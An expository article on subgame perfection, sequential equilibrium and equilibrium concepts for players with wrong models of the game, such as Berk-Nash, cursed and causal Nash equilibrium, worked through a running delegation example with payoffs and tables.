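# Subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium when players have the wrong model of the game

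## Games with several moves, hidden information and wrong models

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what one party gets depends on what the others do. The parties are called players, and they may be people, firms, animals or computer programs. Many of these situations involve several moves. One player acts, another sees part of what happened and responds, and chance affects the result. For such games, economists mostly rely on two solutions, subgame perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, and sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. Both describe players who know the game they are in: who moves when, what each player can do, how likely each chance event is and what each action brings about.

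Players often do not know these things, and sometimes they are wrong about them without suspecting it. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, trace wrong models to biases such as overconfidence and to deliberate simplification by people whose environment is too complex to represent in full. A fairly general theory now describes how such players behave in games where everyone moves once, at the same time, but there are only partial answers for games with several moves. Much of the difficulty comes from the assumptions that the standard definitions make about moves that never happen.

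### Trees, information sets and strategies

An extensive-form game is a game drawn as a tree, with play starting at the root. Each branching point, or node, belongs to a player or to chance, and the branches leaving it are the available actions or possible chance events. Each endpoint has a payoff for every player, which is a number expressing how much that player wants the outcome. Payoffs are scaled so that a player choosing between gambles prefers the one with the highest average payoff.

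A player about to move may not know where in the game tree she is. An information set is a set of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. Bonanno's (2015) textbook includes an example from his own exams. He prints them on white and pink paper so that neighbours get different colours, and a student who has not studied cannot tell whether the questions differ as well. Copying from a neighbour earns an A if the questions are the same and an F if they are not. These two cases are separate nodes, but the student must either copy at both or hand in a blank page at both. For a single decision to make sense, all nodes in an information set must offer the same actions, and none may lie on the way to another. The standard theory also assumes perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they knew or did.

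A strategy specifies a choice, or a probability for each choice, at every information set where the player might have to move, including those she expects never to reach. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, such that no player can raise her payoff by changing only her own strategy. For a given list of strategies, a node is on path if play reaches it with positive probability and off path otherwise.

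Nash equilibrium allows players to plan irrational actions off the equilibrium path, at nodes that play never reaches, because changing those plans would not affect their payoffs. Geffner and Halpern (2023), in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, give an example in which A demands a dollar from B and threatens to destroy the world otherwise. It is a Nash equilibrium for A to make this threat and for B to pay, although A would be unlikely to carry out the threat if B refused.

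### The delegation game

Suppose player 1 can keep a job, which gives him a payoff of 3 and player 2 nothing, or delegate it to player 2. If he delegates, she does the job and then either checks her work, which lowers her payoff by 1, or skips the check. The job succeeds with probability 0.9 if she checks and 0.5 if she doesn't. Success gives each of them 4 and failure gives them nothing.

Suppose he has delegated. She gets 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 on average if she checks and 0.5 × 4 = 2 if she skips, so she checks. Player 1 can work this out in advance, so he expects 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from delegating, which is more than the 3 he gets if he doesn't delegate. He therefore delegates, and the average payoffs are 3.6 for him and 2.6 for her.

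There is another Nash equilibrium in which he keeps the job and she plans to skip. Delegating would then bring him only 2, less than the 3 he gets by keeping the job. She gets 0 whatever she plans, so no other plan would pay her more. He also keeps the job in equilibrium if she plans to check with some probability q of at most 0.625, because delegating then pays him 2 + 1.6q, which is no more than 3. In all these equilibria, her plan includes a choice that she would regret if he delegated.

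Subgame perfection removes them. A subgame is a part of the tree that one could play as a game in itself. In Bonanno's definition, it starts at a node that is alone in its information set and contains everything that comes after, and every information set lies either entirely inside it or entirely outside it. The whole tree is a subgame, and all the others are called "proper". A subgame perfect equilibrium is a list of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every proper subgame, whether or not play gets there. In the delegation game, the only proper subgame consists of player 2's choice and the lottery after it, and its only equilibrium is Check. So (Delegate, Check) is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out (Keep, Skip). In larger trees, one solves the smallest subgames first, replaces each with the payoffs it yields, and works back to the root.

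Player 1 has never watched her choose, so to predict Check he has to know her cost, her reward and both success rates. The prediction is good only if she sees these numbers as he does.

### Beliefs when player 2 cannot tell which job she has

Now give player 1 an easy job that he may delegate in place of the hard one. It succeeds with probability 0.9 whether or not player 2 checks, and success pays him 3 and her 4. She sees that a job has arrived but not which one. The average payoffs are these, player 1's first:

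| | Player 2 checks | Player 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Delegate the hard job | 3.6, 2.6 | 2, 2 |
| Delegate the easy job | 2.7, 2.6 | 2.7, 3.6 |

Her two nodes form a single information set. A subgame cannot start at either node, because it would leave out the other, so the game has no proper subgames. Every Nash equilibrium is then trivially subgame perfect, and (Keep, Skip) is no longer ruled out. Selten (1975) addressed this kind of failure in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, where he renamed his older notion "subgame perfect" and conceded that calling it simply "perfect" had been premature.

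*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) made the players' beliefs part of the solution. For every information set, a solution specifies the probability that the player who moves there would assign to each node if play reached that set. Strategies and beliefs together form an assessment. An assessment is sequentially rational if, at every information set, on or off the path of play, the player's strategy from there on is the best she can do given her beliefs and the others' strategies.

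Let p be the probability that player 2 gives to having the hard job. Checking brings her 2.6 in either case. Skipping brings her 2p + 3.6(1 − p), or 3.6 − 1.6p. Checking is at least as good when 2.6 ≥ 3.6 − 1.6p, that is, when p ≥ 0.625. (The same number came up above as a limit on how often she checks. That is an accident of the payoffs.)

When play reaches her with positive probability, p follows from Bayes' rule: divide the probability that player 1 delegates the hard job by the probability that he delegates anything. If he keeps everything, both are zero and the rule gives no answer. Kreps and Wilson's way out is to imagine that hands tremble. Suppose that every player, at every information set, takes each available action with at least some tiny probability, if only by mistake. Then play can reach every node, Bayes' rule works everywhere, and one can ask what the beliefs approach as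 the mistakes die away. Beliefs that arise as such a limit are called consistent with the strategies. In symbols, slightly simplified from Graf, Engesser and Nebel (2024), in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria*, the belief at a node x in an information set I is

μ(x) = lim Pₙ(x) / Pₙ(I) as n → ∞,

where Pₙ is the probability of reaching the node or the set under the n-th list of strategies in a sequence. Each list in the sequence gives every action positive probability, and the lists converge to the equilibrium strategies. One sequence has to serve for all information sets at once. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both sequentially rational and consistent.

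In the hidden-information game, suppose player 1 intends to keep the job but delegates the hard one by mistake with probability 1/n and the easy one with probability 3/n. For every n, a delegated job is then hard with probability p = 1/4, which is below 0.625, so player 2 does best to skip. If she skips, player 1 gets 3 from keeping, 2 from delegating the hard job and 2.7 from delegating the easy one, so he keeps. So (Keep, Skip) with p = 1/4 is a sequential equilibrium. If the two mistake rates were swapped, p would be 3/4 and she would check. The definition does not restrict which mistakes are more likely. There is also a sequential equilibrium in which player 1 delegates the hard job and player 2 checks, with p = 1.

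The first of these may seem implausible. Delegating the easy job never gives player 1 more than 2.7, and he can get 3 by keeping. Skip is rational only if player 2 assigns a probability of at least 0.375 to player 1 having delegated the easy job, even though that move could not have benefited player 1 and the alternative could have given him 3.6. Sequential equilibrium permits this belief, but whether a sensible player would hold it is part of a long-running dispute about off-path beliefs.

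Consistency still rules out some beliefs. In one of Bonanno's examples, player 1 chooses between a, b and c. After b, player 2 chooses between d and e. Player 3 moves if player 1 chose a or b, but she cannot tell what led to her turn. Under the strategies being studied, player 1 chooses c, so player 3 never moves, and player 2 would choose d. If player 3 did get to move, Bayes' rule would let her be certain that b and then e had happened, because her turn had probability zero. Trembles rule this belief out. The route through e requires mistakes by both player 1 and player 2, while the route through d requires only player 1's, so as mistakes become rarer, the route through e becomes negligibly likely compared with the route through d. A player with consistent beliefs explains a surprise by as few mistakes as possible along any given line of play, and still expects the other players to follow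 their strategies everywhere else.

Consistency also links a player's beliefs at different moments. Graf and colleagues restate a theorem by Hendon and others that if beliefs are consistent, one can test sequential rationality by checking changes of plan at one information set at a time. They also show that this test can fail when beliefs are inconsistent. In their example, a player moves twice, and her beliefs at the two points do not fit together. Judged when she reaches her second move, a certain change to that move would lower her expected payoff from 2 to 0. Judged from her first move, the same change would raise it from 1 to 2. No single change looks worthwhile at the point where she would make it, yet her plan is not the best one given her beliefs at her first move. The test may also fail for players with wrong models, because nothing guarantees that their beliefs at different moments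 fit together.

Kreps and Wilson proved that when players know the game, have perfect recall and judge uncertain outcomes by their expected payoff, every finite extensive-form game has at least one sequential equilibrium, and its strategies are always subgame perfect. They admitted to "some doubts of our own" about their definition of consistency, and Bonanno agrees that it is unclear how to interpret the limit of imaginary mistakes that the definition uses.

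### Three ways to be wrong about the game

The players so far share one correct game tree. To study players who do not, *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) distinguishes the objective game from a player's subjective model. The objective game has the true chances and the true consequences of actions. A subjective model is the set of descriptions of the game that a player considers possible. Formally, each description is a probability distribution over what will happen to the player, given what she has observed and what she does. She need not understand the mechanism that produces these outcomes. A special case is a player who understands the structure of the game and is unsure only about the chances, the consequences of actions and the other players' strategies. The paper's objective game has a single round of simultaneous moves, so these descriptions contain no tree.

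In the delegation game, player 1 may be sure, wrongly, that player 2 skips. He then keeps the job and gets 3 instead of the 3.6 he could have had. Since she never moves, he sees nothing that contradicts his belief. In a self-confirming equilibrium, all players act optimally given their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo stress that this need not involve a wrong model. Player 1 may have the right game tree and may once have thought it quite possible that player 2 checks, but he has no data on what she does.

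Player 2 can be wrong about what actions cause. A check costs 1 and success is worth 4, so checking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by at least 0.25. The true rise is 0.4. If she thinks that checking raises the chance from 0.5 to only 0.6, she expects 1.4 from checking and 2 from skipping, so she skips. Unlike player 1's error, this kind of error can persist despite a great deal of evidence. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who watches a student perform twice and praises or criticises the student after the first performance. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, and nothing he says affects them. But he believes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of his words plus noise. Suppose he praises every above-average performance and criticises every below-average one. The praised students then do worse the next time,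 by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and the criticised ones do better by as much, only because second performances in both groups average out to the mean. The instructor has plenty of data, but because he interprets it through his model, he concludes that praise harms and criticism helps.

A causal diagram represents beliefs about causes as a graph without cycles, whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. In the hidden-information game, the difficulty of the job and the check each have an arrow to success. An intervention sets one variable from outside, which removes the arrows into that variable and leaves the others in place. A player who picks an action intervenes, so she needs to know what would follow from the intervention, which can differ from what usually accompanies the action in the records. Suppose the records come from people who could see the difficulty and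 checked only the hard jobs. Checked jobs succeeded at a rate of 0.9, and so did unchecked ones, since those were all easy. A reader whose diagram leaves out difficulty concludes that checking is useless. If she then skips the check on a hard job, its chance of success is 0.5.

Finally, a player can be wrong about which moves exist. If player 2 is unaware that player 1 might delegate an easy job, she assumes every delegated job is hard and checks it. When the job is easy, she gets 2.6 instead of the 3.6 she would have got by not checking. If player 1 does not know that work can be checked, he values delegation at 2 and keeps the job. Being unaware of a move differs from giving it probability zero, because trembles put some probability on every move in the player's tree but cannot put any on a move the tree does not contain. The theory for one-shot games does not fully cover this error either.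 Esponda and Pouzo assume that at least one description in a player's model gives positive probability to everything she might in fact observe. Player 2's model can satisfy that assumption if she only ever sees success or failure, but player 1's model violates it if he might receive a report of a check.

An outside observer may be unable to tell these errors apart, because player 1 keeps the job whether he thinks that player 2 will skip, thinks that checks do not help, or has never heard of checks. The errors have different effects only once he delegates, perhaps by accident, and she checks. If he expected her to skip, he sees at once that he was wrong about her. If he thought that checks do not help, he would need a run of results, and a model that allows for a success rate as high as 0.9, to discover his error. If he had never heard of checks, he has just seen something that his model of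 the game did not include, and neither Bayes' rule nor any equilibrium above determines what he should think next.

### Uncertain or misspecified

A subjective model is correctly specified if it contains the true description and misspecified if it does not. Someone who knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0 and 1 is very uncertain, but her model is correctly specified, and with enough tosses she will learn the chance. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, the coin is fair but the observer considers only the values 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 possible. She ends up certain that the chance is 0.6, because that value fits the data best of the four, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which captures how badly one probability distribution fits data generated by another. If she considers only 0.25 and 0.75 possible, the two fit a fair coin equally well, and her belief swings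 forever between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other. Players in this theory do not question their models, so in both cases she never suspects that hers is wrong.

The delegation game shows the same contrast. Player 2 knows that unchecked jobs succeed half the time but is unsure of the success rate of checked jobs. If she considers 0.6 and 0.9 possible, she checks when she gives 0.9 at least an even chance, and a record of a thousand checked jobs would convince her of 0.9 in any case. If she considers only 0.6 and 0.7 possible, the same record convinces her of 0.7. She then expects 1.8 from checking and 2 from skipping, so she skips. If she considers only 0.8 and 0.85 possible, her model is again misspecified, and she settles on 0.85, which is wrong. But she expects 2.4 from checking, so she checks, as she would if she knew the truth.

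## Equilibrium in one-shot games when players have the wrong model

A player's data usually depends on her own choices. If player 2 never checks a job, she never finds out how often checked jobs succeed. Beliefs and behaviour therefore depend on each other, and an equilibrium for players with wrong models has to determine them together. Berk-Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo first circulated in 2014 and published in 2016, does this for games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. It is named after John Nash and R. H. Berk, a statistician who worked out in 1966 what someone with a wrong model ends up believing.

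### Berk-Nash equilibrium

In the objective game, chance draws a state of the world and a private signal for each player. Each player sees her own signal, chooses an action, and then observes a consequence, which together with her action determines her payoff. A feedback function specifies what she observes for every combination of state and actions. She may see everything that happened, or little more than her own payoff.

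Once everyone's strategy is given, there is a true probability Q(y | s, x) that a player observes consequence y after signal s and action x. The other players' behaviour is already included in Q, so Q changes when they change their strategies. Her subjective model is a set of alternatives to Q. Each alternative, Qθ, has a label θ, which might stand for a success rate or the slope of a demand curve. To measure how badly θ fits, Esponda and Pouzo use a weighted Kullback-Leibler divergence:

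K(σ, θ) = Σ p(s) σ(x | s) Σ Q(y | s, x) ln( Q(y | s, x) / Qθ(y | s, x) )

The inner sum runs over consequences y and gives the ordinary divergence for action x, which is zero if θ gives the consequences their true probabilities. The outer sum runs over signals and actions and weights each pair by the probability p(s) of the signal times the probability σ(x | s) that the player responds to it with x.

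A list of strategies is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief for each player that meets two conditions:

1. Optimal choice: every action she takes with positive probability maximises her expected payoff given her belief.
2. Best fit: her belief gives positive probability only to descriptions θ that minimise K(σ, θ).

Nash equilibrium keeps the condition on choice but requires correct beliefs in place of best-fitting ones.

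The weights reflect the fact that a player only gets data about the actions she takes. Suppose she is undecided between two descriptions and updates by Bayes' rule. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. After t rounds, the odds against the worse description have grown roughly like e^(tD), where D is the gap between the two values of K. An action she takes in a tenth of the rounds supplies a tenth of the observations. If she never takes an action, its weight is zero, and she can believe anything about it that her subjective model allows.

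As a numerical example, take player 2's choice in the delegation game by itself, as a decision she makes about each job she receives. Jobs succeed with probability 0.5 if she skips the check and 0.9 if she does it. Suppose she considers two descriptions possible. The "weak-check" description puts the success rate at 0.5 without the check and 0.6 with it, and the "strong-check" description puts it at 0.3 without and 0.9 with. Each is right about one action and wrong about the other, so her model is misspecified.

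If she always skips, the weak-check description fits perfectly, while the strong-check one has a divergence of 0.087. She then believes that checks are weak, expects 2 from skipping and 1.4 from checking, and skips. If she always checks, the strong-check description fits perfectly, while the weak-check one has a divergence of 0.226. She then expects 2.6 from checking and 1.2 from skipping, and checks. Both are Berk-Nash equilibria, although she earns 2 in the first and 2.6 in the second. In a third equilibrium, she checks about 28% of the jobs. Both descriptions then fit equally badly, so she can believe any mixture of them. If she gives the weak-check description probability 0.7, she expects 1.76 from either action and is willing to alternate. That expectation is wrong for both actions, even though she takes both regularly.

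A player's behaviour can also generate data that make her want to change it. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from Yaw Nyarko, a monopolist with no costs can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the true revenues are 68 and 20. She believes sales fall along a straight line as the price rises, with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between 3 and 3.5. The true line has intercept 42 and slope 4, which she does not consider. If she always charges 2, the best-fitting line has intercept 40 and slope 3. It predicts a revenue of 100 at the high price, so she wants to charge 10. If she always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts more revenue at 2 than at 10, so she wants to charge 2.

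So neither price can be an equilibrium by itself. In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, she charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. Her best-fitting line then has intercept 40 and slope 10/3, and on that line both prices bring in about 66.7. In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo interpret the two probabilities as how often she charges each price over time, not as deliberate randomization.

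Every finite game has a Berk-Nash equilibrium, provided that players may randomise and that any description in a player's model which gives zero probability to a possible observation has others in the model, arbitrarily close to it, that give every possible observation positive probability. Without the second condition, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 1/4 and action B with probability 3/4. The agent considers only two descriptions of these probabilities: (0, 3/4), under which she prefers A, and (1/4, 1/4), under which she prefers B. If she takes A with any positive probability, its successes rule out the first description, and she then prefers B. If she takes only B, the first description fits perfectly, and she then prefers A.

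Drew Fudenberg's lecture slides, *Esponda and Pouzo [2016]: Berk-Nash equilibrium*, contain a short existence proof for the case in which every description allows exactly the observations that can really occur. The proof adds an imaginary partner for each player. The partner picks the description, and the partner's payoff is how well that description fits the data from the player's actions. A Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game is a Berk-Nash equilibrium of the original.

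### When it reduces to Nash or self-confirming equilibrium

A game is correctly specified at given strategies if each player's model contains the true Q for all her actions. It is strongly identified if each player's best-fitting descriptions all agree about the consequences of every action, including those she doesn't take. If both conditions hold, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

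If the game is correctly specified but not strongly identified, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is still self-confirming. The best-fitting descriptions are exactly right about the consequences of the player's chosen action, but they may disagree about the consequences of her other actions. In an example from Fudenberg's slides, staying out yields 0, while going in wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise. The player considers winning chances of 0.1 and 0.6 possible and gives 0.1 a probability of 0.9. She therefore expects going in to yield −0.7, so she stays out and never gets the data that would correct her belief. This is both a Berk-Nash and a self-confirming equilibrium, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because going in actually yields 0.2 on average.

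A player is correctly specified if she has the right probabilities for consequences, even if she misunderstands the mechanism that produces them. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a government that thinks unemployment depends on inflation, when it actually depends on how far inflation exceeds what the public expected. For any fixed expectation, some intercept and slope make the government's equation match the true distribution at every policy. Its equilibrium policy is therefore the one it would choose if it understood the economy. This requires the public's expectations to stay fixed while the government considers alternatives, as they do when both sides move at once.

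### A buyer who ignores what a sale reveals

Fudenberg's slides also contain a small version of the "lemons" problem. An object is worth 1, 2 or 3 to its seller, with equal probability, and 2.5 more than that to the buyer, but only the seller knows the value. Both submit bids, and if the seller's bid is no higher than the buyer's, they trade at the buyer's bid. The seller can't influence the price, so he bids what the object is worth to him.

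If the buyer bids 2, she gets the object when its value to the seller is 1 or 2, which happens two times out of three. It is then worth 4 to her on average, so she gains 2, and her expected payoff is 4/3. Her best bid is 3, which always succeeds and brings her an object worth 4.5 on average, for an expected payoff of 3/2.

Now suppose she considers only descriptions in which the seller's bid is unrelated to the object's value. After each round, she sees both the bid and the value, even if no sale took place. The best-fitting of these descriptions has the correct distributions of bids and of values but omits the connection between them. She therefore expects any object she buys to be worth 4.5 to her, whatever she paid.

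| Buyer's bid | Chance of a sale | True expected payoff | Payoff she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 7/6 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/2 | 3/2 |

She bids 2 and earns 4/3 instead of 3/2. She understands that a higher bid would succeed more often, but not that the additional objects it would win her would be the best ones.

This may not last, because she expects to gain 2.5 on each purchase but gains only 2. The slides raise the question of whether she would notice, and how fast. The answer depends partly on what feedback she gets. Esponda and Pouzo also consider a buyer with the same wrong model who learns an object's value only when she buys it. If she bids 2, she sees only objects worth 3.5 or 4.5 to her, and concludes that objects are worth 4 on average. She then expects a payoff of 1 from bidding 1, 4/3 from bidding 2 and 1 from bidding 3. So she still bids 2, but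 now her average gain per purchase matches what she expected, and her payoff estimates are wrong only for the bids she doesn't make.

### Cursed equilibrium

In *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2005) based a general solution for games with private information on the mistake that Fudenberg's buyer makes. They mainly wanted to explain the winner's curse. When bidders have different information about an object worth the same to all of them, the winner tends to be the one whose information was too favourable. In laboratory auctions, bidders often fail to allow for this, and the average winning bid exceeds the object's average value.

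A cursed player knows how often the others take each action but underestimates how much their actions depend on what they know. Let σ(a | t′) be the true probability that the others take actions a when their private information is t′, and let σ̄(a | t) be the average of this over t′, given her own information t. She responds as if the probability were

χ σ̄(a | t) + (1 − χ) σ(a | t′),

where χ is a number between 0 and 1. If χ = 0, she makes no mistake, and the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium with private information. If χ = 1, she is fully cursed and learns nothing from what others do. A χ-cursed equilibrium exists in every finite game for every χ. The curse makes no difference if nobody's payoff depends on what the others know.

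Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with a used car on offer for $1,000. With probability one half it is a lemon, worth nothing to anyone. Otherwise it is worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. The seller agrees to sell only a lemon, so a buyer who understood this would refuse. A cursed buyer thinks that a car on sale is good with probability χ/2, so she values it at $1,500χ. She agrees to buy if χ exceeds 2/3, and always gets a lemon. The curse causes a trade that should not happen, whereas in Fudenberg's example it prevents worthwhile trades. Both buyers underestimate how much quality depends on whether the seller agrees. At a fixed price, this leads the buyer to overvalue the car. When the buyer sets the price, she overlooks that a higher offer would attract better quality.

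Esponda and Pouzo prove that the Berk-Nash equilibria are exactly the fully cursed equilibria if players observe the state and everyone's actions after each round, and are convinced that the two are unrelated given their own information. Their proof doesn't cover χ between 0 and 1, the values that matter most for the data. In the experiments that Eyster and Rabin analyse, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fits better than χ = 0, except in one condition of one experiment.

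The assumption of equilibrium is more doubtful than the mistake itself. Cohen and Li (*Cursed Rationalizability*, 2026) ask why players with enough experience to know how often others take each action would not notice that they keep losing money. Laboratory evidence partly supports this objection, since the winner's curse fades among extremely experienced bidders. But moderate experience does not remove it, and managers of construction firms who bid for real contracts did no better in the laboratory than students. Cohen and Li therefore still assume that players make the mistake, but drop the requirement that they know the distribution of play. They start from all possible actions and repeatedly delete those that are not a cursed response to any belief about the actions that remain.

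In some games this is enough to predict what happens. In one of their examples, the state is good with probability ¾. Player 1 sees the state and takes part only if it is good, which is best for her whatever player 2 does. Player 2 doesn't see the state. If she enters, she gets 1 when player 1 takes part. When player 1 stays away, she gets −1 in the good state and −5 in the bad one. Since player 1 stays away only in the bad state, entering is worth ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−5) = −½, and player 2 should stay out. If she is cursed, she thinks player 1's absence is unrelated to the state, so she expects to get ¾ × (−1) + ¼ × (−5) = −2 from entering when player 1 stays away. Entering then seems to be worth ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−2) = ¼, so she enters. She can make this mistake without a record of past play, because she can work out from player 1's incentives how often player 1 takes part.

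It is also unclear what cursed players believe. Cohen and Li cite a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues in which people bid against computers that copied the bidders' own earlier behaviour. The results counted against the view that cursed bidders literally hold false beliefs about how opponents' actions depend on the opponents' information. The Berk-Nash derivation gets cursed behaviour from such a belief, so the results also count against it as an account of what bidders think, though it may still predict correctly what they do.

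### Causal Nash equilibrium

A description in Berk-Nash equilibrium is a table of probabilities, one for each consequence of each action. It need not contain any account of why the action has those consequences. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, put causes into the definition. Their players know that some causal mechanism connects actions to outcomes, but not which one. Each player assigns probabilities to several causal models, where a causal model is a causal diagram together with the probabilities that go with it. If the others choose b, a player's expected payoff from action a is

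U(a, b) = Σ P(g) Σ Pg(c | do(a), b) u(c).

The outer sum runs over causal models g, and P(g) is her probability that g is the true one. The inner sum runs over consequences c, and u(c) is what each is worth to her. The expression do(a) marks her action as an intervention. A causal Nash equilibrium is a list of actions, one per player, that forms a Nash equilibrium when each player's payoff is her own U. (The paper's formula for games leaves out the sum over models, but the decision rule behind it contains that sum, and the definition makes no sense without it.)

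The decision rule rests on Leonard Savage's theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms acts as if she were maximising expected payoff under her own probabilities. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (2019), a longer paper by the same authors, adds the axiom that choosing an action amounts to intervening on a variable in the true causal model.

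Suppose that player 2 has two causal models of her work. In one, a check raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, as it really does. In the other, no arrow leads from the check to success, and every job succeeds with probability 0.7. If she gives the first model probability w, she expects a check to raise the chance of success by 0.4w. Since she needs a rise of at least 0.25, she checks when w is at least 0.625. The definition can handle uncertainty about causal structure, and it keeps players from mistaking a correlation for an effect within any model they consider.

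However, the definition does not require these beliefs to fit what happens in equilibrium, even though Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues call the probabilities "posterior beliefs", which suggests that player 2 has learned from something. If w is 0.2, she skips every check, and half her jobs succeed, although the model she favours predicts 70%. Skipping is still part of a causal Nash equilibrium. It could not be part of a Berk-Nash equilibrium with the same two models, because the first model fits perfectly whether she checks or skips, so she would have to believe it, and then she would check.

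This also limits the concept's usefulness for studying wrong models. In the paper's set-up, the true causal model is one of the candidates, so players are normally uncertain rather than misspecified. A player may give the true model probability zero, but the definition then takes her beliefs as given instead of deriving them from her error. The existence result is also narrow, because it requires that whenever two actions are available, all the actions between them are available too. This rules out a choice between only checking and skipping unless players may randomise.

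Finally, the players move simultaneously. Applying the definition to the delegation game means letting player 1 choose between Keep and Delegate while player 2 commits to Check or Skip. If both are certain of the right causal model, U is the true expected payoff, and a causal Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The profile (Keep, Skip), which subgame perfection ruled out, is then an equilibrium again, because player 2 has no information set at which she could reconsider. She also can't revise her probabilities for the two causal models after seeing player 1 delegate, even though he would have kept the job if he thought checks were useless.

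## How a wrong causal diagram changes what a player expects

In a causal Nash equilibrium, players start with their causal beliefs, and nothing connects those beliefs to data. Ran Spiegler connected them in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2014, published 2016). His player has unlimited data and makes no arithmetic mistakes, and her only error is to interpret the data through a wrong causal diagram.

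### Fitting a diagram to data

Let p be the true long-run distribution of a set of variables x₁ to xₙ, one of which is the player's own action. Let R(i) stand for the direct causes of xᵢ according to her diagram. She then believes

p_R(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | x_R(1)) × p(x₂ | x_R(2)) × … × p(xₙ | x_R(n)).

Every factor on the right is a true frequency. For each variable, she looks up how often each value occurs given each combination of its supposed causes, and multiplies these frequencies together. If her diagram has an arrow between every pair of variables, the formula is the ordinary chain rule of probability and her belief is correct. Each missing arrow stands for a correlation she ignores. If she draws no arrows, she believes all the variables are independent.

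Spiegler suggests that someone could know all the factors and still be wrong about the joint distribution because her records may be incomplete. Suppose some records contain a person's diet and blood test result, others contain the blood test result and health, and none contain all three. A natural way to fill the gap in a record of the first type is to guess the person's health from the health of others with the same blood test result. The completed records then have exactly the frequencies that the formula gives for the diagram diet → blood test → health, even if nobody believed in that diagram.

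### The dieter

Spiegler's best-known example is about a dietary supplement. Half of all people are healthy, whether or not they take it. A certain blood chemical is high only in people who are unhealthy and don't take the supplement. The true diagram is therefore supplement → chemical ← health. A dieter reverses the second arrow and believes supplement → chemical → health. She correctly thinks that the supplement lowers the chemical, but wrongly thinks that the chemical harms health. Being healthy adds 1 to her payoff, taking the supplement subtracts 0.4, and the chemical has no direct effect on it.

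Suppose a share s of the people in her records take the supplement. A normal level of the chemical is found in the healthy half of the population and in the unhealthy people who take the supplement, who are a further 0.5s of the population. The share of people with a normal level who are healthy is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5s), or 1/(1 + s). Everyone with a high level is unhealthy. The supplement guarantees a normal level, while without it the level is normal half the time. She therefore puts her chance of health at 1/(1 + s) with the supplement and at half that without it. She perceives a benefit of 0.5/(1 + s), although the true benefit is zero.

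| Share taking the supplement | Perceived chance of health with it | Perceived chance without it | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The supplement seems to be worth 0.5 if nobody takes it, so she starts, but only 0.25 if everybody does, so she stops. It looks less useful as more people take it because the group with a normal level then includes more unhealthy people whose level it has lowered. At s = 0.25 the perceived benefit equals the cost, so she is willing either to take it or not.

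These numbers match Spiegler's slides, *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (2017), where the equilibrium share for a cost k between 0.25 and 0.5 is (1 − 2k)/2k. In the slides, however, s is how often one person, learning from her own history, takes the supplement over the long run. The 2014 paper uses a medication as its example but does the calculation for a government that thinks public debt slows growth, when in fact slow growth raises debt. That government wavers between spending and austerity if it values growth between two and four times as much as its spending programmes, which is equivalent to a cost between 0.25 and 0.5.

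Spiegler calls the solution a personal equilibrium. Every action the player takes with positive probability must maximise her expected payoff, given the belief she forms by fitting her diagram to the data her own behaviour produces. The exact definition needs trembles. If everyone takes the supplement, nobody has a high level of the chemical, so the data contain no rate of health at a high level to put into the formula, and no record of what happens to people who go without. Spiegler therefore considers behaviour in which the player takes every action with positive probability, and every action with probability above some small ε is optimal given her belief. A personal equilibrium is a limit of such behaviour as ε goes to zero. One always exists, though the player may have to mix actions, as the dieter does.

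With trembles, a few people forget the supplement. Half of them are unhealthy and have a high level of the chemical, so the dieter puts the chance of health without the supplement at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, however few such people there are. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a survey of this research, describes the case a little differently, saying that someone who always takes the supplement sees no correlation between the chemical and the disease and infers that the supplement doesn't work. In Spiegler's version the correlation fades, but the rate of health stays at 0 among people with a high level and 0.5 among those with a low level. The dieter still thinks the supplement is worth 0.25, so at a cost of 0.2 she would take it forever.

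Apart from its trembles, personal equilibrium is a special case of Berk-Nash equilibrium. Without trembles, never taking the supplement and always taking it would both be Berk-Nash equilibria when the supplement costs 0.4. If nobody took it, the dieter could believe that it doesn't affect the chemical. If everybody took it, she could believe that anyone who stopped would fall ill. Trembles rule out both beliefs by adding a few accidental observations of the other choice.

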